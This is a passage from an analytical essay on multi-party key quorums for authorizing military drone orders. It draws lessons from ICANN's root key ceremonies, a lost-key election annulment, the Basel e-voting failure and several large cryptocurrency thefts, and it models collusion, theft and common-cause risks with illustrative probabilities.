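Choosing key holders who are more likely to refuse an illegitimate order would help more than adding ministers. Suppose each minister has a 60% chance of signing such an order when the president insists, and someone outside the executive has a 10% chance. If two ministers and the outsider must all sign, the order gets through 3.6% of the time. If only ministers hold keys, the order gets through 4.7% of the time with six required signatures, and it takes seven to do better than the mixed group. If each key holder is available 90% of the time, all three members of the mixed group are available 73% of the time, but all seven ministers only 48%. This calculation overstates the protection ministers provide, because it assumes that each decides independently.

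Clipper's two agencies show that officials in different departments are not necessarily independent. An official's independence depends more on who can dismiss, prosecute or pay them and who guards their home. It also depends on where they get their information. A judge with lifelong tenure is well protected from dismissal, but if the defence ministry is the judge's only source on a supposed invasion, the judge may approve the same false story as the defence minister.

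A signer who is independent of the president can still be dependent on someone else. In South Korea the opposition held a majority in the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court criticized both sides for failing to compromise. An opposition leader whose signature was mandatory could have refused a justified deployment to extract a concession on the budget. Requiring a signature from any one of several outsiders is therefore safer than giving one of them a veto.

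### Protecting signers from coercion

Even an independent official may sign at gunpoint. Yoon's ministers were in his office when he announced his decision. If their signing devices had been there too, he could have refused to let anyone leave until they signed. Holders should therefore sign from separate places, with their devices kept outside the president's premises. The president would then need to send people to several buildings at once, which takes longer and involves more people who might refuse or raise the alarm. The holders' guards should also answer to someone other than the president, who could otherwise order them to force the holders to sign.

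A signing device could accept a second code for use under duress. The device would appear to sign as usual, but the signature would be invalid and the other holders would receive an alert. But an attacker who expects the drones to launch at once will soon notice that they haven't, and may punish the official. A fixed delay between the last signature and the launch would hide the difference for a while. It would also let an official who gave a genuine signature under threat withdraw it after escaping.

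The right length for such a delay depends on the order. An hour's delay could be disastrous during an air raid, but it seems a minor drawback when the order is to send armed machines into a parliament. On the night of 3 December, members of the Assembly needed only about two and a half hours to gather and vote.

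## Lost and unavailable keys: the internet's root key and two elections

An authorization gate blocks an order when a required signature is missing, whether the official refused to sign, lost the key, or could not open the safe that holds it. A legitimate order can therefore be blocked without any attack, and quorums outside the military have already faced this problem. The quorum guarding the key that signs the top level of the internet's domain name system has kept working since 2010, despite a jammed safe and a pandemic. But two elections, one held by a society of cryptologists in 2025 and the other by a Swiss canton in 2026, ended up with votes that nobody could decrypt.

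### The root key and its holders

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An attacker who can forge its answers can send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to make this harder. A signature at the root, the top of the system, authenticates the keys of endings such as .org, and signatures made with those keys authenticate the names below. A resolver, the computer that looks up names for an internet provider's customers, can follow this chain up to the root key, whose public half it already stores.

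The root key signs only a short list of working keys, which the US company Verisign uses for daily signing. If the root key's signatures expired, resolvers that check them would reject the answers they received, and their users would lose access to most of the internet.

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key sits inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it. Under the arrangement adopted in 2010, each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from outside ICANN and Verisign, and at least three must take part to switch on a module. Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares, and any five of them can help restore the key from an encrypted backup if ICANN loses the use of its modules.

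The recovery shares are useless without the backup, which stays in the guarded sites, so five dishonest holders would still need to break in or get help from someone on the staff. This makes spare shares safer to have. The crypto officers' credentials are less like the shares in FROST, because each module contains the whole key and only checks that enough credentials are present before using it. A thief who defeated the module's protection would not need any of the officers.

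### A key ceremony

ICANN normally holds four signing ceremonies a year. In outline, a ceremony goes like this:

1. ICANN staff and the officers enter a secure room, and staff open two safes. One contains the modules, and the other contains the officers' credentials in locked deposit boxes.
2. Each officer opens a box with a metal key brought from home.
3. Staff start a computer that has no hard disk or network connection, and check that its software matches the published version.
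4. Three officers present their credentials, which switches on a module.
5. A Verisign representative reads out a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the list of working keys. Everyone compares it with the fingerprint of the file on the computer.
6. The module signs the list. Staff copy the signatures to a memory stick, switch the module off, seal the equipment in numbered bags and lock it away.

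ICANN publishes the script, broadcasts the ceremony and has auditors review it. The fifth step would also suit the drone order. Before signing, officials could phone each other and compare fingerprints of the structured text, which would expose a device that displayed one order and signed another.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that one of the safes would not open. The ceremony could not have gone ahead even if every officer had been present with a key. A locksmith drilled the lock, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late.

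Internet users noticed nothing, because each ceremony produces signatures for the following quarter. ICANN already had signatures through the end of March, which left it almost seven weeks to open the safe or move the ceremony to Virginia.

Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling, and ICANN says they temporarily had to attend remotely. For the April 2020 ceremony, several officers sent ICANN their metal keys in sealed bags, and staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so the next one could wait until early 2021.

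Both changes kept the system running by weakening the officers' control. An officer who has mailed the key to California can object on a video call but can no longer withhold it. Once nine months of signatures exist, whoever holds them can run the system without the officers for that long. This is tolerable for the root key because the signatures cover only a fixed list of working keys. Drone orders signed in advance would be far more dangerous, because the president could choose when to use them.

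### Replacing the root key

A key can also become unusable because the machines that check signatures have the wrong public key. ICANN postponed its first replacement of the root key by a year, to October 2018, when data suggested that too many resolvers lacked the new one. According to ICANN, the second replacement came about because an upgrade to new hardware security modules required a new key, KSK-2024.

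According to a presentation from DNS-OARC, an association of people who run domain name servers, the new key appeared in the root on 11 January 2025 and was due to take over signing from the old key on 11 October 2026. The old key's revocation is scheduled for 11 January 2027. IANA, the arm of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, explains in *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) that the standby period of nearly two years gives everyone time to install the new key. It also means a replacement is ready if the old key fails early.

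Resolvers that update automatically accept a new key only after they have seen it for 30 days in a list signed with the old one. If a thief used a stolen root key to introduce a false successor, ICANN would have those 30 days to notice and revoke it. Before the switch, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they recognize had recognized KSK-2024. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe the work as largely invisible to the public. A search in early December 2026 found no published account of how the switch went. A serious failure would probably have made the news, because it would have cut off the users of every resolver that lacked the new key.

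For a drone fleet, getting the new key to 95% of control units might not be enough. If ten of 200 units were in storage and missed the key change, their drones would ignore a valid order. A long overlap period, when units accept both the old and new keys, reduces this risk, but during that period a thief needs to steal only one of the two keys.

### What custody costs

Four ceremonies a year with three officers each require at least twelve return journeys, some between continents. If each trip takes three days, the officers together spend 36 days a year on a few minutes of signing. ICANN also has to pay its staff and auditors and guard two sites all year. These demands are small for something that billions of people use, but the arrangement works only because ICANN knows months in advance when it will need the officers.

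Emergencies can happen at any hour, so each of the five offices in the 3-of-5 rule would need several people to always have someone ready to sign. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. The government would then have to vet, train and protect about 25 people, five times as many as the rule seems to require.

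Adding people also creates more opportunities for misuse. If the 25 work in five fixed teams, and each person has the 5% chance of approving an illegitimate order used in the earlier illustration, any one team would approve the order 0.12% of the time. A president who can wait for another shift can try all five teams, which raises the chance to about 0.6%. Having the officials themselves carry their devices everywhere would avoid this, but the devices would be easier to lose.

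### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the main professional society for people who design and break codes. In autumn 2025 it held an election for three directors, a president, a vice president, a treasurer and a secretary. IACR (2025) announced that members would vote through Helios, an online system that lets anyone check the count without revealing individual votes.

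In the version the association used, each of three trustees had a secret number with a public counterpart. The software combined the three public counterparts into one public key, which was used to encrypt the ballots. The matching secret key was the sum of the three secret numbers, so two trustees could not work it out without the third.

Helios never needs to rebuild that key. It can add up encrypted ballots without decrypting them, and each trustee then uses their number to remove one layer of encryption from the total. If any number is missing, the total stays encrypted. The rule is therefore 3-of-3, the same kind of split as Clipper's but with three holders instead of two.

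The association chose this rule so that no two trustees could collude to learn the result or read individual votes, according to its statement, which the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure* reproduces. But one trustee had irretrievably lost his private key, which the association called an honest mistake. In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, Schneier identifies him as the well-known cryptographer Moti Yung.

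heise online's *WTF* remarks that these experts evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The choice looks wrong in hindsight, partly because the possible harm was so uneven. Helios makes trustees prove that they have decrypted the total correctly, so two colluding trustees under a weaker rule could have spied on their colleagues' votes but could not have faked the result. Losing one key under the stricter rule destroyed the whole election.

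The association annulled the vote and started a new one at once. Turner, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports that the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whose term as president was ending, took his place.

### Spare shares and backup copies

The new threshold lets the association lose one share and still count the votes, but it also lets two trustees read them. Suppose each share has an independent 2% chance of being lost before the count, and keep the illustrative 5% chance that a share is open to misuse:

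| Rule | Too few shares survive | Enough shares are open to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.03% | 0.0006% |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a lockout about 50 times less likely but misuse nearly 60 times more likely. More trustees would reduce this trade-off. The 5-of-7 rule, which ICANN uses for its recovery shares, makes both lockout and misuse less likely than 3-of-3 does, although a small society may struggle to find seven people willing to look after a key.

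The association could also have kept the 3-of-3 rule and told each trustee to store a second copy of their share somewhere else. If the two copies get lost independently, a trustee loses both 0.04% of the time, and the chance of a lockout falls to 0.12%, the same as under 2-of-3. But a second copy also makes each share easier to steal, because a thief needs only one of the two. If the 5% is the risk of theft for each copy, all three shares are exposed 0.09% of the time, which is about eight times safer than 2-of-3. If the danger is dishonest trustees, the copies add hardly any risk, because those trustees could misuse their shares anyway.

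Backups would probably have been the better remedy for the accident that actually happened. But they do little good when a trustee dies, quits or refuses to take part. If someone else can use the dead trustee's copy, that person was already a key holder. A threshold below the full number of trustees covers these cases as well as lost keys. Officials who approve orders should have backups too, but copies can fail together, as they did in Basel.

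### Basel-Stadt's two passwords

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt was running a trial of electronic voting for citizens abroad and for a few voters with disabilities. Its State Chancellery (Staatskanzlei) organizes votes and publishes its security plans. The Chancellery's *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (2025) says the keys that encrypt and decrypt the votes come from two passwords, one for the administrators and one for the electoral board. Its *Konzept E-Voting* (2025) says the administrators handle the technical side, while the board supervises the vote and decrypts the electronic ballot box.

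The plan puts the administrators' password and the board's password on separate USB sticks, with backups, and gives the sticks to different people so that the passwords are together only for decryption. Each stick needs a PIN and encrypts its contents. Decryption requires both passwords, so this is a 2-of-2 rule with copies. If a stick holding the administrators' password breaks, a backup can replace it, but no number of copies of that password can replace the board's if it is lost.

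The safe for the computers, by contrast, has an eight-digit code split between two groups of people. Each group knows four digits, and one person from each can open the safe, so the canton doesn't depend on any particular individual. Half of this code helps an attacker far more than one of Clipper's components would, because it leaves only 10,000 possibilities to try. At ten attempts a minute, that takes at most 17 hours, so the locked office around the safe matters as much as the code.

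On 5 March 2026, three days before a national vote on four questions, the canton of Basel-Stadt told the federal government that a preparatory step had gone wrong and that it might be unable to decrypt the votes. It told the public the next afternoon. Marco Greiner, the canton's spokesman, said in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) that staff had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none had worked. IT experts tried several times to fix the problem but also failed, according to PCtipp's *E-Voting-Panne im Kanton Basel-Stadt* (2026).

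Meanwhile the electronic ballot box stayed open. It held about 1,800 votes according to Friday's announcement and 2,048 when voting closed at noon on Saturday, so roughly 250 more people used a channel that the canton already expected to fail. Luca Urgese, a member of the cantonal parliament, asked in Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026) why the canton had not closed it or posted a warning. One voter abroad asked for another way to vote as soon as she heard about the problem, but the canton told her it was too late.

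According to a footnote in the official result, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), 2,048 electronic votes were unreadable and remained uncounted. The margins on all four questions were too wide for these votes to change the outcome. But Conradin Cramer, the head of the cantonal government, told the cantonal parliament that a violation of these voters' political rights had to be assumed, as SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* reports. The trial was not obviously short of money. The parliament had set aside 5.9 million Swiss francs for it over ten years, according to a report by Regierungsrat Basel-Stadt, the cantonal government, though that sum covered much more than looking after keys.

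### Why the sticks failed together

The canton commissioned an external investigation, and prosecutors opened a criminal case. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026) quotes the prosecutors as saying that police specialists had found signs that raised an "initial suspicion of electoral fraud". Such a suspicion justifies an investigation but does not establish that anyone committed a crime. A search in early December 2026 found no published results from either inquiry.

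Chance alone is a poor explanation for all three sticks failing. If each had an independent 1% risk of failure, all three would fail together one time in a million. A single cause that affected all three, whether accidental or deliberate, is much more likely.

*A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by the security researcher behind Reversemode, suggests sabotage. Sticks of this kind often erase themselves after too many wrong PINs, so anyone with access to all three could have destroyed their contents without knowing the code. The canton's plan names only one current model of PIN-protected stick, so a shared defect could disable all three, as could a mistake in preparing the set. Reversemode therefore goes too far in claiming that three secure sticks cannot fail at once by accident. Stefan Rothenbühler, a security specialist quoted by SRF, suspects a local error and mentions forgotten expiry dates as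 a common one.

Reversemode also assumes that the sticks held the passwords of individual members of the electoral board, but Basel's plan describes one password for the whole board and another for the administrators. Losing every copy of either password would have locked the ballot box.

The backups would have been better if they had shared fewer weaknesses. The canton could have kept one copy on a stick from another manufacturer and another on paper in a sealed envelope, in a different building and with a different person in charge. Each extra copy adds a risk of theft, but a broken seal would at least show that someone had opened the envelope, and a thief would still need the other board's password.

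Basel suspended its trial until the end of 2026, and Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026) reports that the canton's government wanted to put funding from 2027 on hold. The federal authorities still cleared the three other cantons in the trial to use electronic voting in June. A release of 17 April in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* says that these cantons had reviewed their procedures and taken extra precautions, and that a repeat was very unlikely. By the end of November, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026), five cantons wanted to expand electronic voting.

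### Recovering from a lost signing key

Losing a key does less permanent damage in a system that checks signatures than in one that decrypts votes. Ballots encrypted for a lost key can never be read. If a judge loses the key for approving drone orders, the gate can register a new one, as long as enough people are left to approve the change.

A strict rule for changing the list of key holders can prevent officials from replacing lost keys. Suppose the same five officials approve orders under a 3-of-5 rule and changes to the list under a 4-of-5 rule. If one loses a key, the other four must all sign to replace it. If two lose their keys, the remaining three can still send out drones but can't change the list. With a 2% annual chance of loss per key, and no replacements during the year, officials would lose two or more keys in about 0.4% of years.

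Finding lost keys early helps a great deal. The officers who sign for the root key have to use their credentials regularly, so they discover a broken one during an ordinary ceremony. Officials who approve only a few grave orders in a decade would need drills, in which each could sign a harmless message once a month for the gate to check. The signed text would have to identify the message as a test, and the gate would have to refuse to accept it as an order. If the officials replaced every lost key immediately after the monthly drill, the chance of losing two in the same month would be only about 0.03% a year.

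As a last resort, a separate group could be able to replace lost keys, much as ICANN's recovery holders can restore the root key. The group's power would need tight limits, because a president could falsely claim that the judge's key was lost and ask the group to register a loyalist's instead. The gate could announce each proposed replacement to all the existing holders and wait 30 days before accepting it, as resolvers do with a new root key. During that time, the judge could prove that the old key still worked by signing a message with it, and the gate would cancel the change.

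A delay of 30 days is acceptable when the other holders can still approve orders, but not when the capital is under attack and three of the five keys are missing. ICANN had weeks of signatures in reserve when its safe jammed, the cryptologists could vote again, and Basel could leave 2,048 votes uncounted without changing a result. A government that needs to launch its drones within minutes has none of these options, so it will want more spare holders and more copies of the keys, but a thief could steal any of these extra keys.

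## Thefts in which the required number of keys signed

Many cryptocurrency firms protect customers' money with k-of-n rules, and thieves have found ways to satisfy those rules. In two of the largest thefts, from Ronin in 2022 and Bybit in 2025, the attackers obtained as many valid signatures as the rule required without breaking any cryptography, and the software released the money.

### Ronin's nine keys

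Players of the online game Axie Infinity use Ronin, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). Ronin's bridge held money that players had brought over from Ethereum, a larger blockchain. The bridge paid out a withdrawal when at least five of nine computers, called validators, had signed it. On 23 March 2022 attackers used five validators' keys to withdraw 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million digital dollars. In a statement quoted by UPI (2022), the FBI valued the theft at $620 million and blamed Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers linked to the North Korean government.

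Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators itself. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attackers deceived one employee and used that access to get into the company's systems, which gave them four signatures. The fifth came from a validator run by the Axie DAO, a separate organization connected with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle, the DAO gave it permission to sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attackers could still use it three months later through Sky Mavis's systems.

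A thief nominally needed five of nine separate keys. If each key independently had the 5% chance of misuse used in the earlier illustration, this rule would let through only 0.003% of illegitimate withdrawals. But one intrusion exposed all four of Sky Mavis's keys. If those four are treated as a group with a single 5% chance of misuse, the risk rises to about 1.1%. The leftover permission raised it to 5%, the same as for a single key.

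Sky Mavis discovered the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company originally set the threshold at five because some validators lagged behind the network. It raised the threshold to eight after the theft. If each validator is available 90% of the time, this change reduces the chance of completing a legitimate withdrawal from 99.9% to 77%.

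The company called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to increase it, eventually to more than 100. More validators help only if people outside the company control them. If one company ran 60 of 100 validators and the threshold were 51, a single intrusion would again yield enough keys to steal the funds.

Officials could easily repeat the mistake of leaving an old permission in place. Before a trip, an attorney general might let the president's office approve orders on her behalf for two weeks, then forget to revoke the permission. The gate should require an end date for any such permission and reject signatures made under it after that date.

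A smaller theft on 16 November 2026 seems to have involved a similar weakness. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) reports that the owners of a wallet requiring several signatures had added a feature that can let one chosen key spend money alone. An analyst who examined the transactions believes the attacker misused this feature and so never had to get the required number of signatures.

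### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large amount of ether in a wallet with a 3-of-6 rule. On 21 February 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, gave the last of three approvals for what looked like a routine transfer. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, says that Bybit's finance chief phoned Zhou half an hour later to say all the ether was gone. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

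The signers used a website run by Safe, which supplies wallet software. Attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the site in a way that affected only Bybit. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) conclude that the site probably showed each signer the expected transfer while sending different instructions to the signer's device. The signers approved those instructions, which gave the attackers control of the program that ran the wallet.

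Each signer had a separate signing device that could have shown the difference. According to Cyfrin, a blockchain security company, Zhou admitted that he "didn't check fully" what his device displayed. Even a careful signer might have missed it. Rivas and colleagues show that the crucial details would have appeared as code that few people can read, and that Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier.

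Bybit (2025) said that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Bybit had an interest in that finding, but DL News also reports that the two investigations agreed. If they were right, this theft is a more serious warning about quorums than the Ronin theft. Three honest people kept their keys safe and signed personally, but the money still went to thieves. A 6-of-6 rule might not have prevented the theft, because the other three signers would have used the same website.

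A stricter rule for reconfigurations could have helped. The wallet required three signatures both to move money and to replace its own program. If replacing the program had required five, the wallet would have rejected the altered text, whatever the signers' screens showed. The attackers would have had to fool two more people, who might have wondered why a routine transfer needed their signatures.

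### Drift and Binance in 2026

On 1 April 2026 attackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Changes to its settings required signatures from two members of a five-person council. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the attackers apparently misled two members into signing harmful changes in advance. Signatures on Solana normally expire within minutes, but the attackers used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely.

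Drift replaced a council member on 27 March, which happened to cancel the signatures the attackers had collected. By 30 March they seem to have obtained new ones. Two days later they used them to take over the exchange's settings, lift its withdrawal limits and empty its accounts in about 12 minutes. SolanaFloor's *Six-Month DPRK Plot Behind Drift’s $285M Exploit Shocks Crypto Community* reports that Drift later linked the theft to a North Korean group with "medium-high confidence". A fake trading firm had spent months winning Drift's trust by meeting people in person and depositing $1 million.

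The time window in the drone order would stop a president from saving up signatures in this way.

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 was far larger. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency hack ever, and the FBI again blamed TraderTraitor, according to The Paypers' *EU entity may have lost USD 106 million, says ZachXBT* (2026). Binance said it had found no evidence that any wallet's key had leaked. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thinks the attacker could probably make Binance's signing system sign any transaction the attacker chose, according to Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026).

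*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some money in wallets that can pay out without human approval, so that customers don't have to wait. The Binance theft did not involve the failure of a human quorum, but it matters for officials who might let software sign for them. Binance's wallets used different types of keys on different blockchains, but this variety gave little protection because one system could direct them all. Similarly, five officials with excellent keys would be no safer if each device automatically signed whatever the president's office sent.

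Companies that issue digital dollars and other tokens froze about $2.7 billion of the Binance money, by TRM's count. Sky Mavis raised new funds to repay Ronin's users. A government has no similar way to undo an order to fire on a crowd once drones have carried it out, so the signing requirement for drones has to prevent more of its failures.

CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) reports that TRM classed about 15% of hacks in the first half of 2026 as compromises of infrastructure or operations, and that these caused about 76% of losses. This category includes thefts in which the required number of keys signed, but it probably also includes thefts from systems with only one key, and the figures don't count attacks that a quorum stopped. They therefore don't show how often quorums fail, but they do show that attackers gain a great deal by targeting the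 people and computers around the keys.

### Four routes to wrongful authorization

An illegitimate order can obtain a valid approval in several ways, and different remedies work against each:

| Route | What the key holders do | Example | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing collusion | Sign an order they know to be illegitimate | A president's allies approve a coup | Holders with different loyalties, and named signatures |
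| Stolen keys | Nothing, because someone else uses their keys | Sky Mavis's validators | Well-guarded, separate devices |
| Concentrated control | Leave several keys in the hands of one person, company or system | Sky Mavis's four keys and its leftover permission | Limits on how many keys anyone can control |
| Shared deception | Sign honestly, but misunderstand what they are approving | Bybit and Drift | An independent display and independent information |

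(Coercion, a danger in the South Korean case, produces the same signatures as collusion, but from unwilling holders.)

Requiring more signatures works best against collusion and theft, provided that a plotter has to corrupt each extra person or break into each extra device separately. It helps little if the same company controls the extra keys, or if the extra signers see the same false information on their screens.

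Named signatures also lose much of their value when signers are deceived. Bybit's records could identify three people who approved the theft, but none of them meant to. A minister who knowingly signed an unlawful drone order could claim to have been deceived in the same way. To test that claim, investigators would need a record of both what the minister's device displayed and what it signed.

### A single event that compromises everyone

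The binomial formula assumes that keys fail independently. To allow for a common-cause failure, let c be the chance that one event compromises every key, and let B be the chance of wrongful authorization from the binomial formula. Then:

Wrongful authorization = c + (1 − c) × B

For a 3-of-5 rule, a c of 1% gives the 1.1% mentioned at the start: 1% plus 99% of 0.12%. The table keeps the 5% chance of misuse per key and shows the effect of adding holders or making the shared event less likely:

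| Rule | No shared event | 0.1% chance of a shared event | 1% chance of a shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.22% | 1.1% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 7-of-13 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

The quorum is still worth having, since even with a 1% chance of a shared event, requiring three of five keys is about five times safer than requiring one. But increasing the number of holders from five to thirteen removes only about a tenth of the remaining risk, while making the shared event ten times less likely removes about four-fifths. A government with five reasonably careful key holders should therefore next find out what they have in common.

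These percentages are illustrative, and c is particularly hard to estimate because shared events are rare and often unprecedented. Before February 2025, Bybit would have had little basis for estimating the chance that someone would alter Safe's website only for Bybit's signers.

### Separate devices and suppliers

Signing devices are one of the easier shared weaknesses to remove, because a government can buy them from different companies. How it divides them matters, however. Suppose attackers have an independent 1% chance of compromising each supplier, which would expose every device from that supplier, and each key also keeps its own 5% risk. Under a 3-of-5 rule:

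| How the five devices are divided | Wrongful authorization |
|---|---|
| One supplier for all five | 1.1% |
| Two suppliers, with three devices and two | 1.3% |
| Three suppliers, with two, two and one | 0.44% |
| Five suppliers, with one each | 0.19% |

When three of five officials must sign, buying their devices from two suppliers is slightly worse than buying from one, because one company still supplies enough devices to expose a full quorum and the second is another company that attackers could exploit. The risk falls only if no company supplies more than two of the devices, which requires at least three suppliers. Under that arrangement, at least three officials can also still sign if a faulty update disables every device from one supplier, whereas with two suppliers the fault might leave only two.

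But different brands may contain the same chip or use the same software. Even if Bybit's signers had carried devices from three manufacturers, Safe's website would have sent all of them the false text. The officials' devices should therefore receive orders through different networks, with separate staff maintaining them. This costs money and slows repairs, and five small suppliers might each be easier to compromise than one good one. If the risk per supplier were 10% instead of 1%, five suppliers would give a total risk of about 2.4%, which is worse than a single supplier with a 1% risk.

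### Independent displays, delays and disclosure

Each official's device should display the order from the signed text itself, because other screens can be altered, as they were at Bybit. Rivas and colleagues recommend signing devices that show readable messages, but warn that existing ones cannot always translate complicated instructions into readable form. They suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet, limited to the few kinds of transfer it needed. This also supports using the structured drone order, whose fields should leave no room to hide one instruction inside another.

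Researchers have begun testing trustworthy approval screens for AI agents, but no screen can ensure that officials read what they sign. Phoning colleagues to compare fingerprints would not necessarily have helped Bybit, because all three devices signed the same altered text and their fingerprints would have matched. Someone would have had to use a separate computer to compute the fingerprint of the transfer Bybit intended.

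Drift's council had no delay between approving a change and carrying it out. BlockSec argues that a delay would have given people time to notice and block the takeover. But a delay helps only if someone is watching, and Ronin's theft went unnoticed for six days after the money had left. Bybit discovered its theft when ether went missing, and none would have gone missing during a delay. The drone gate should therefore send each pending order to a monitor who did not sign it and who can read it on independent equipment.

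Disclosing who controls each key would expose concentrated control like that found at Ronin. A public list could name the office that holds each key, who can dismiss the holder, and anyone else with permission to sign for them. However, the list would help attackers choose whom to approach, as the fake trading firm did at Drift. It seems best to publish the offices and any permissions, and give details of devices and suppliers only to an independent auditor.

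### When the key holders are officials

Officials have some advantages over an exchange's executives. Executives approve transfers so often that one more attracts little attention, while an order to send armed drones into the capital should make anyone read it carefully. A president could weaken this advantage by holding frequent exercises that require signatures. Officials can also ask what an order is for, and several of them may know the capital well enough to notice that something is wrong.

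In most other respects, the officials are in a worse position than Bybit's signers. Bybit's attackers were outsiders who had to break into a supplier before they could deceive anyone, whereas a president can deceive all five officials by controlling the intelligence briefing they receive. Even if their devices displayed the order correctly, the officials would still approve it because they believed in an uprising that wasn't happening.

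Suppose each official who relies on a false briefing has an 80% chance of believing it and signing. If all five rely on it, a 3-of-5 rule lets the order through 94% of the time. If two of them have their own sources and only a 20% chance of being fooled, the figure falls to 65%. Under the two-branch rule, which would require signatures from at least one of those two and two of the other three, it falls to 32%. These figures are invented and assume that the officials decide separately, but they suggest that independent information helps much more when the rule requires a signature from someone who has it.

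If the key holders belong to the same party, the same threat can make them all more likely to collude, even if nobody has deceived them or stolen their keys. Five ministers might each refuse to help a president seize power in an ordinary year, but all become more willing if they expect to lose the next election and face prosecution afterwards. Their chances of colluding also rise together if one superior can dismiss them all. Buying devices from five suppliers doesn't reduce this risk. A key holder from outside the executive would help, but would need staff who can check the briefing by calling hospitals, local police and the mayor.

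## Emergency approvals and the cost in time

Officials who phone hospitals and the mayor before signing are harder to deceive, but every call takes time. A government may therefore want an emergency path, a faster or less demanding approval rule for urgent orders. Arbitrum, a blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum, has such a path, and timed records show how its elected Security Council has used it.

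### Fast and slow changes on Arbitrum

People who own Arbitrum's digital token govern the network through an organization called the ArbitrumDAO, with one vote per token. They also elect the twelve members of the Security Council, six each year. Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council* says that members elected from March 2026 onwards serve two years. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* gives three routes for changing the network's software:

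| Route | Who must approve | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency action | Nine of the twelve council members | None |
| Routine action by the council | Nine of the twelve council members | At least 18 days after approval |
| Proposal by token holders | More votes for than against, with a minimum turnout | At least 42 days from the first poll |

The blockchain network Arbitrum delays changes so that users who object have time to withdraw their money. Its Security Council may skip the delays only in a "true security emergency", such as a critical flaw that threatens one of the network's chains, and must later publish a full report on what it did and why. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024), for instance, explains a repair of two flaws that could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions.

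A government could usefully copy this arrangement's emergency path, which removes the delay but still needs as many signatures as routine maintenance. Routine maintenance needed only seven signatures before the requirement rose to nine, according to ChainSecurity, a firm that audited the change.

Since nine must sign, any four members can block an action. The constitution accordingly advises against electing more than three people from one organization.

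According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members*, each of the twelve members receives $5,000 a month in Arbitrum's token, or about $720,000 a year in total. In return, the foundation, which helps run the network, wants people who will get up at 3 a.m. for a drill. It also wants them spread across time zones so that some are awake at any hour, whereas five officials in one capital usually sleep at the same time.

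### How long two emergencies took

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an emergency repair made on 13 October 2025. At 12:23 p.m. New York time, the foundation alerted the council to a flaw that could have made computers on the network disagree about its transactions. A meeting began at 12:45 with eleven of the twelve members available. The text of the repair was ready to sign at 1:48, 85 minutes after the alert, and the repair took effect at 2:30, after 42 minutes of checking and signing.

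In May 2026, preparation took almost 66 hours and signing took 40 minutes, according to a later notice from the Arbitrum Foundation. In both cases, requiring fewer signatures would have saved little time. But a language model might draft a drone order in seconds, and then nearly all the delay would come from the people who had to check it.

The May emergency was also not very urgent. The flaw would have let anyone stop the token holders' proposals from taking effect, but an attack would have had to wait in a seven-day queue, where the council could have cancelled it. The council could also have repaired the damage afterwards. But its routine route takes at least 18 days, longer than an attack would have taken. If a government has only an instant route and a very slow one, moderately urgent business will go through the instant one. A middle route lasting a day or two would reserve the instant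 route for real emergencies.

### The freezing of stolen money

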